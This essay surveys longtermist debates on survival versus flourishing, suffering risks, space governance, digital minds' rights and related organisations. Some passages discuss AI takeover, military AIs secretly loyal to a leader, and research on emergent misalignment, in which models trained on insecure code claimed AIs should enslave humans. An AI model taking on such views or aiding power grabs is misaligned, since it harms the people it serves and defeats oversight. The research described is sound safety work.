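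A defender of Maxipok could also rely on a weaker assumption than Dichotomy, namely that most of the things that could become locked in and make the future predictably worse would destroy over 90% of its value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on, because governments that want very different futures can still cooperate to avoid ending the world.

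MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This covers more of what matters but is harder to apply, because we need to know which decisions would make the future better. The complaint about the definition is fair, but the world government example shows where even a rule of thumb could do real harm, and governments often have to choose between security and freedom.

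### Surviving multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill compares the two priorities with a simpler model, in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S (for Surviving) is the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century, and F (for Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if we do. He measures F as a percentage of the value of a best feasible future, one so good that he thinks we have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better.

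He illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of what it could be. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

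The ratio varies widely with the starting estimates. The first three rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the last two are for a future that is likely to go well.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
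| 80% | 70% | 14 points | 24 points | 1.7 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

Flourishing has more room for improvement when F is lower than S. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) settles on a ratio of about 100 after allowing for his uncertainty. The possibility of aliens lowers F further, because some of what our descendants achieve might only replace what aliens would have achieved with the same resources. If the best future were worth 100 units and we expected 10, and aliens would otherwise use half of our resources equally well, his formula would lower F from 10% to about 7.7%.

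These ratios compare complete solutions, and nobody will solve either problem completely. They can still guide priorities if the same amount of effort would solve a similar fraction of each problem.

### Why a good future might be far from the best

The ratio of 36 depends on F being low, so it matters whether a civilisation that avoids catastrophe would achieve only a tenth of what is possible. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew could succeed because the island is large and close, because it navigates well, or because it sends out several boats. The essay is about the island's size, which represents how wide a variety of societies would be near-best. If the variety is wide, we could expect to reach one of them without aiming for it.

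They think the island is small because a future could be excellent in most ways and still lose most of its value through a single flaw. A free and peaceful society might mistreat its digital workers, for example, or never use most of the resources within reach. This is clearest if value is the product of several factors. A civilisation that scored 60% on each of five factors would achieve only 0.6^5, or about 8%, of the possible value, and one that scored zero on any factor would achieve none.

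If we averaged the same five scores instead, the civilisation would achieve 60%. So the size of the island depends partly on whether one moral failure makes everything else less valuable or is just one bad thing among many good ones. Moral views that put no limit on the value of adding happy lives also make the island small. On these views, a utopia confined to our solar system would achieve almost nothing compared with one that filled 10^22 star systems. Someone with more ordinary values might give the solar-system utopia 90%, and the last row of the table implies they should put survival first.

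MacAskill recognises that people find it hard to care about this shortfall. Most of us imagine utopia as a society like ours with its worst problems solved. He thinks the gap between today's world and that utopia may be tiny compared with the gap between that utopia and the best future we could achieve. But people in the lesser utopia would have nothing to complain about, so some may doubt that we should risk much to improve on it.

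### If survival is bad in expectation

MacAskill assumes that F is positive. If it is negative, preventing extinction does harm. But the benefit of raising F depends only on S, so with S at 80%, raising F by one percentage point still adds 0.8 points.

That is useful to people who can't tell whether the future will be good. Suppose someone thinks F is equally likely to be +20% or −10%. Their expected F is +5%, so raising S by a point adds 0.05 points on average, but there is an even chance that it makes things worse. Raising F by a point adds 0.8 points in either case. If they made F clearly positive, preventing extinction would become valuable too.

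Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, collected comments from people who voted in the forum's debate. One voter considered the value of the future positive "but not robustly so", and thought improving it was a safer bet if anyone could find a way to do it. Another, John Salter, thought the far future looked bad on average, so reducing extinction risk just made a bad gamble more likely to go ahead. When Colbourn asked why he didn't work to increase the risk, Salter replied that doing so would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. So a pessimist can oppose spending money on preventing extinction without wanting to cause it, and can still support efforts to make the future less bad.

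In the model, only futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero count as failures to survive, so a permanent hell counts as survival with terrible flourishing (F). Preventing the worst tyrannies is therefore work on F, even though most people would call such a tyranny an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill accepts that reducing the risk of astronomical suffering might be the top priority on some values. He suspects, though he is far from certain, that increasing the good in good futures is usually better, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate or accidental horrors, and because people who work on suffering risks have struggled to find anything that reliably helps. The second reason also seems to count against his proposal, since it isn't obvious that improving good futures is any easier.

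### Saving the worlds most likely to fail

Preventing extinction may be worth less than the model suggests even if the future is good on average. Trammell (2018) points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that preventing a catastrophe is evidence about the kind of world we have saved. If we stop a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened, we probably live in a world prone to violence, and its long-term prospects may be poor.

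MacAskill works through an example. The world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if a catastrophe was going to happen and we prevented it, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because 38 out of every 40 catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. The expected value of F in the world we saved is therefore

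0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Preventing the catastrophe is worth only about a fifth of what we would have thought from the average.

With slightly different numbers, preventing the catastrophe would be harmful. If F is 22% in the well-run world and −2% in the badly run one, the average is still 10%. But F in the world we saved is 0.95 × (−2%) + 0.05 × 22% = −0.8%. So we could correctly believe the future is good in expectation and still make things worse by preventing catastrophes.

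How much this matters depends on the risk. An asteroid can hit a wise civilisation as easily as a foolish one, so we can't infer from deflecting it how the survivors will behave, although a world that couldn't deflect it without our help may be badly organised. Trammell therefore concludes that we should distinguish between kinds of risk instead of just minimising the total. The correlation could also go the other way. If running a powerful mind takes very little computing power, AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it can contain more value for the same resources. MacAskill thinks the pessimistic correlation is stronger but admits that this is debatable.

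### What if the danger never ends?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can make reducing this century's risk less important than longtermists think. Suppose each century we survive is worth one unit and every century has a 10% risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 units.

Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the future's value from 9 units to 10, a gain of one unit, which is the value of a single century. At 1% risk per century, the total would rise from 99 to 100, the same gain. The gain is never astronomical, because humanity would face the same danger again in the next century.

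Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which humanity will be much safer. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one, the future is worth 9,000 units, and removing this century's risk adds another 1,000. Mogensen noted in Tremlett's symposium that much of the case for longtermism arguably depends on this hypothesis.

Thorstad's argument matters less to the choice between survival and flourishing, because continuing danger reduces the value of both. With a permanent 10% risk per century, making every future century 10% better would add 0.9 units, while removing this century's risk would add one. If we are in a time of perils, the figures are 900 and 1,000, which is the same ratio. MacAskill can therefore leave the chance of surviving later centuries out of his model, as long as neither kind of work changes that chance.

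Lasting changes in institutions could lower the risk in every century. If better government cut it from 10% to 5% per century, the future's value would rise from 9 units to 19, a gain ten times as large as that from making only this century safe. So someone who accepts Thorstad's model has a reason to look for lasting improvements, even if they care only about survival.

Such improvements have to last, which probably requires some kind of lock-in. Mogensen guessed that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought much about it. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely.

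### Can anyone make the far future better on purpose?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is doubt about tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring. He estimates that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times as neglected, which would make work on flourishing 1,000 to 10,000 times as valuable if it were equally tractable. But he claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark", which shows how seriously he takes the doubt.

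People already want to avoid dying, but hardly anyone feels as strongly about how people use distant galaxies. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Some forum users doubted that a figure meant for choosing between ordinary safety measures is much use for thinking about extinction. MacAskill doesn't expect Americans to spend that much, but he thinks better evidence of danger will eventually turn some of this hidden demand for safety into action.

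This makes flourishing both more neglected and harder to make progress on. Warning people about something they already fear should be easier than persuading them to care about something new. MacAskill adds that some people will resist changes that cost them power or money, such as welfare rights for AIs. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for settling space would probably need international agreement. New fields also take years to become useful, so if AGI arrives within about three years, work that starts now may come too late.

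He also offers reasons for optimism. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, doubling would solve a hundredth, and solving a tenth would take about 1,000 times the resources. Few problems are that hard unless they are impossible in principle or nobody has any idea where to start. A decade ago, many people thought preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics was nearly hopeless, and he thought so about AI. Research and new organisations then gave people useful things to do.

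The precedent is encouraging, but those fields had an advantage. Nearly everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic would be bad, so researchers only had to work out how to prevent one. Someone trying to improve values or institutions for millions of years also has to know which ones are better. Tremlett told the forum that he felt uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, since visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. In the symposium, the AI researcher and philanthropic adviser Tyler John described such changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he admitted that this description was cynical and oversimplified.

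This objection is strongest against attempts to impose a specific ideal. It is weaker against efforts to keep a dictator from taking permanent control, because people with very different ideals can support those efforts. But the further someone moves from preventing obvious disasters towards making good futures better, the less agreement they can expect and the less sure they can be that they are helping.

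### One debate about several questions

The EA Forum debated this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, "on the margin", work against "our extinction" is better than work to improve the value of "futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant that they were supposed to consider where the next person or donation would do the most good. Tremlett asked them to treat the two kinds of work as separate and to count futures under an immortal dictator, or full of suffering, on the "value" side.

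The comments are more informative than the vote tally because people weren't all answering the same question. A footnote defined "our" as belonging to Earth-originating intelligent life, including AIs. William Kiely said in Tremlett's thread that this completely changed the meaning, since an AI takeover that killed every human wouldn't count as extinction if the AI survived. He ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly.

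Owen Cotton-Barratt, another forum user, followed the official definition and disagreed. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but under that definition nearly all work on it counted as improving futures where "we" survive. He saw war as the main threat to intelligent life as a whole. So two people who both wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe could end up at opposite ends of the scale.

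The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt showed that the possible futures fit poorly on a single line. In a comment on Tremlett's announcement, he guessed that an AI takeover would have only about a one-in-three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century. He also ranked several futures from best to worst: control by an enlightened human society, a human dictatorship, human extinction, the destruction of all life on Earth, takeover by misaligned AI, and various futures of extreme suffering. He ranked AI takeover below the destruction of all life because aliens might otherwise settle our part of space, and he expected them to share more of our values than the AI would.

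Many voters agreed with the statement because they doubted that anyone could do much about the quality of the future. A user called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder to do. Derek Shiller disagreed because most people already have reasons to worry about extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. David Mathers wrote "I genuinely have no idea", which DiGiovanni called the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

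Others thought the debate was a mistake. The user jackva objected that few projects clearly fall on one side, and that publicly trading off extinction prevention against other goals would alienate people. Another user compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which can kill you or leave you with a much worse life. People can decide to drive carefully without knowing which of these outcomes they are trying to avoid.

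## What should people with different values do?

Someone who expects the future to be wonderful and someone who expects it to be full of suffering can both sensibly fund AI safety research, but they are much less likely to agree about pandemics. The table gives rough ratings of five kinds of work from four moral positions, assuming the work achieves its aim. The ratings for the symmetric total view also depend on a guess that the future will be good on balance. The last column is for people who respond to deep uncertainty by relying on the effects they can foresee, because strict cluelessness would give no ratings.

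| Kind of work | Symmetric total view | Suffering-focused view | Concern mainly for existing people | Deep uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | High | Near neutral | High | High |
| Aligning AI | Very high | Medium to very high, depending on the method | High | Medium |
| Reducing s-risks | Medium | Very high | Low | Unclear |
| Widening moral concern to animals and digital minds | High | High | Low | Medium |
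| Preventing concentration of power | High | High | Medium | Medium |

S-risks get a medium rating on the total view, even though a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, because Gloor expects the future to offer far more room for creating happiness than for preventing suffering. A classical utilitarian who agrees with him will therefore usually look for ways to create happiness. A total utilitarian who thought the future was bad would drop the first row but could keep most of the others.

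People who care mainly about those already alive have little reason to work on s-risks, because most of the possible victims don't exist yet. That could change if people alive today might live for thousands of years or upload their minds, since they could then be among the victims. Widening moral concern is also a low priority for this group if they leave out existing animals, but it might come first if they count farmed animals. AI alignment matters to them because an AI could kill people alive today or cure ageing. Many in the group would therefore want to solve alignment quickly as well as safely.

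Preventing a pandemic is attractive to people who don't trust anyone to predict the distant future, because it saves people who would otherwise die soon. Better treatment of farmed animals also has foreseeable benefits. S-risk work is less attractive to this group because nearly all its expected benefit lies in the distant future.

Preventing concentration of power does fairly well under every set of values considered here. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes how advanced AI could help a small group seize a country, for example if military AIs were secretly loyal to one leader. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and companies could train their systems to refuse to help with coups.

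MacAskill also gives an argument for concentrating power. Suppose a good future requires right answers to five questions, each decided by a different group with a 50% chance of getting it right. All five would go right only about 3% of the time. A single ruler with a 40% chance of being right about everything would do much better. But MacAskill warns that people may misjudge who is responsible enough to hold power, especially if they choose themselves. Anyone worried about suffering would also want to know what would happen in the 60% of cases where the ruler gets something wrong.

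### Why AI might matter more than pandemics

Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good outcomes more likely. The same moral theory could move from one category to the other if the facts changed. Even classical utilitarianism, for example, would be downside-focused if attempts to create vast amounts of happiness were almost certain to fail.

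As things are, he thinks a view clearly qualifies as downside-focused if it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or maybe 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Someone who gives suffering only ten times as much weight may have priorities closer to a classical utilitarian's than to a negative utilitarian's.

For a downside-focused altruist, creating a paradise is usually a poor use of effort. Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance that space settlement leads to astronomical suffering. If the first future contains one unit of suffering and the second a million, turning the first into a paradise would prevent 0.1 expected units, while lowering the chance of the second from 10% to 9% would prevent 10,000.

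Preventing nuclear war and pandemics is harder to judge. Human extinction would stop our descendants from spreading suffering through space, but Gloor estimates a chance of about 80% to 90% that these catastrophes would only delay settlement. The rebuilt civilisation could be worse than ours, as he and Althaus feared. With an 85% chance of recovery, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering only if the rebuilt civilisation would cause at least 18% more suffering than ours (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

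Gloor tentatively thinks the benefits of prevention don't quite make up for the greater chance of space settlement. But nobody can predict the suffering of a future civilisation to within 18%, so "near neutral" seems fairer than a confident negative rating. He is more worried about projects that only make recovery after a collapse more likely, because they could help a worse civilisation reach space. Emergency food supplies, however, might mainly help survivors rebuild from a better starting point, with less hardship to damage their values.

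AI differs from other extinction risks because, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argued, an AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself. Preventing an AI takeover therefore affects who settles space more than whether anyone does. A compassionate AI might still need workers and simulations, but unlike an indifferent one, it would accept slightly less efficient designs to avoid making them suffer.

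Someone who sees little value in preventing extinction still has a strong reason to care about alignment, but alignment work could backfire if it only nearly succeeds. For example, engineers might give an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, and the AI might then fill simulated forests with such minds because people enjoy nature. An AI with humane values could also attract threats from a hostile AI.

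Gloor therefore rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to these dangers, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. He favours AI systems that people can correct, and thinks early systems should not try to specify human values in full. He especially supports policies that prevent an arms race, since rushed developers are more likely to make the worst mistakes.

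MacAskill puts more emphasis on giving AIs good values, partly because an AI that takes over might leave humans a flourishing society on Earth. This conflicts with Gloor's view, but MacAskill has a partial answer. He would like AIs to be uncertain about morality and able to improve their views, because an AI with a somewhat flawed way of reasoning can correct it, while an AI with flawed values will probably try to preserve them. He doubts companies will build such AIs, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy.

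### Space law, expiry dates and digital rights

MacAskill's proposals in the Forethought essay are mostly for people who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives. He says he hasn't examined them deeply and expects many to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

He wants governments to delay large-scale space settlement and agree on rules before anyone can profit from breaking them. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war. Nearly all other resources that anyone will ever use are outside the solar system, where whoever arrives first might be able to keep what they find.

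A treaty could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. It might take effect only when the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's, which could make it easier for governments to accept now. MacAskill also suggests adding a clause to new space laws that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Hardly anyone expects such travel soon, so few people would have a strong reason to object, but it is also hard to get governments to take the subject seriously.

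An agreement about who owns a star would leave open what the owner may do with it. MacAskill asks whether owners should be free to create beings that suffer terribly. For a downside-focused person, that question matters much more than how governments divide the stars.

MacAskill's second proposal is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. If digital minds think much faster than humans, 20 calendar years could be too long, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after computers have performed a set amount of computation.

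Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a modest precedent for agreeing on temporary terms first. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates are most useful when people don't yet know which rule is right. They are less attractive for a ban on torturing digital minds, because a later government could let the ban lapse by doing nothing. Someone focused on suffering might want temporary rules for dividing up outer space but permanent protection against the worst abuses.

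MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early decisions about their rights could affect nearly everyone who ever lives. At one extreme, people could own digital minds as they own software. At the other, digital minds could own property, sell their labour and vote, in which case they would soon have almost all the votes. He doesn't know what a good arrangement would be, but thinks discussion should cover economic and political rights as well as protection from suffering.

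Paying AIs for their work might give them less reason to seize power, but giving them too many rights too early could make seizing it easier. People who care about existing humans might therefore support protecting AIs from suffering but oppose giving them the vote.

### Why not cause extinction?

DiGiovanni argues that preventing extinction needn't be a priority, but rejects the view that pessimists ought to bring extinction about. Some people come to that view because preventing extinction may seem pointless or worse if the future looks bad.

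Violence would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Tomasik compares this to the way the Unabomber's attacks tarnished other critics of technology. Most people already want to prevent suffering, but he fears that violence would make them distrust anyone who talked about it.

DiGiovanni also thinks altruists should cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs. Gloor gives the example of two people who weigh happiness and suffering identically but disagree about whether the future will be good. If each thought it right to sabotage the other's work, both would waste their efforts on a dispute that neither could settle. A general rule against sabotage protects pessimists too, since optimists could otherwise use the same reasoning to justify sabotaging them.

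DiGiovanni adds that an attempt to cause extinction might only cause a lesser catastrophe. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warned, such a catastrophe could make a miserable future more likely. Gloor estimates that the survivors would probably rebuild and eventually settle space.

Finally, the moral view behind the attempt could be wrong, and such extreme actions go strongly against common sense. Most non-consequentialist views also forbid killing people to improve the overall outcome. Gloor himself thinks morality includes respect for other people's life goals as well as compassion, and most people's goals require humanity to survive.

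DiGiovanni's practical reasons depend on circumstances, and they might not apply to a hypothetical method that was secret, painless and certain to work. Rights and respect for other people's goals would still count against using it. As Pearce pointed out, no such method exists, so the practical reasons are strong even for someone who thinks only suffering matters.

### Offering cooperation in exchange for safeguards

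Tomasik thinks people who fear space settlement should make a deal with its supporters, accepting expansion in return for more care to prevent suffering. For example, settlers could promise not to spread wild animals or run simulations containing miserable minds.

He doubts that opponents could stop settlement anyway, because whoever continues to develop the technology will gain power, and those people will tend to be the ones who want to use it. As an invented example, suppose a campaign against settlement has a 1% chance of preventing 100 units of suffering, while a compromise has a 30% chance of preventing 10. The campaign prevents one unit in expectation and the compromise prevents three, so aiming for partial success can be better than aiming for complete victory.

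The deal would also help if Tomasik is wrong about space, since stopping settlement would then be a mistake by his own standards, while safeguards would still be useful.

Groups with different values often deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and respond to betrayal. Tomasik cites Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The most successful programs never betrayed a partner first, but did retaliate. Similarly, donors on opposite sides could cancel campaigns that would only offset each other. If each side had planned to spend $1 million, this would free $2 million for something they both value.

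An agreement would be hard to enforce because people who support space settlement today can't bind settlers who leave centuries from now, and opponents lose much of their leverage once the ships have gone. A condition written into space law, such as the one MacAskill suggests, would be more reliable than a promise between charities. It would work best if someone could check what settlers were doing and had the power to stop them.

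Some safeguards also require much less sacrifice than others. Gloor imagines a future in which 99% of people flourish and 1% suffer greatly. Nearly everyone could support a reform that helped the suffering 1% and left the others alone. Only people with strongly downside-focused views would want to prevent the whole future for the sake of that 1%. These people therefore have a good reason to look for targeted solutions, which they can pursue with allies instead of against almost everyone's opposition.

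### What organisations are doing

Forethought works mainly on making the future better if humanity survives. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes plans for 2026 that included research on how AIs should respond to people seeking power, ways to detect AIs with secret loyalties, deals that might give misaligned AIs a reason not to take over, and space governance, which it planned to study with Toby Ord. It was also seeking money for work on digital rights. Its budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if it could expand. In January 2026, Forethought published a series of papers on how countries might develop AGI together.

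The Sentience Institute's research on moral concern could help people who want to protect animals and digital minds. The Center for Reducing Suffering works on suffering-focused ethics and how to put it into practice.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on s-risks from advanced AI. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers spitefulness, sadism and other traits that might lead an AI to create suffering deliberately. The Center's researchers contributed to experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task changes an AI's behaviour much more widely. The Center's *Research* page describes models that learned to write insecure code and then, on unrelated questions, claimed that AIs should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

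One remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before using the model. The bad examples look like obedience to an unusual request, so the model is less likely to adopt the behaviour in general. This has reduced emergent misalignment in several experiments, though a model that avoids malice in a laboratory test might still behave differently when it has real power.

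The Center's other main programme tries to prevent disastrous conflicts between AIs. Two AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes ways to change how they bargain that would leave both better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, they could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. To satisfy people worried about digital suffering, the simulation would have to contain no beings that could suffer.

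Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that cares about digital minds could build a successor that cares slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as a meaningless symbol appearing on a screen. A rival would then have reason to threaten to display the symbol instead of threatening to torture anyone. The successor must concede no more to the new threat than the original AI would have conceded to the old one, or the original AI would have a reason not to build it.

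These methods could backfire. AIs that expect conflict to do less damage might make larger demands, just as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni also warns that attempts to change how AIs bargain could have large, harmful side effects, and so plans to start by testing for narrow mistakes in the AIs' reasoning.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that many intuitive ways to reduce s-risks can have unintended consequences, and that its own work on AI personalities and bargaining could make things worse. It has therefore started a third line of research, "strategic readiness", to work out when it is safe to act. The Center hoped to raise $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire someone for that research.
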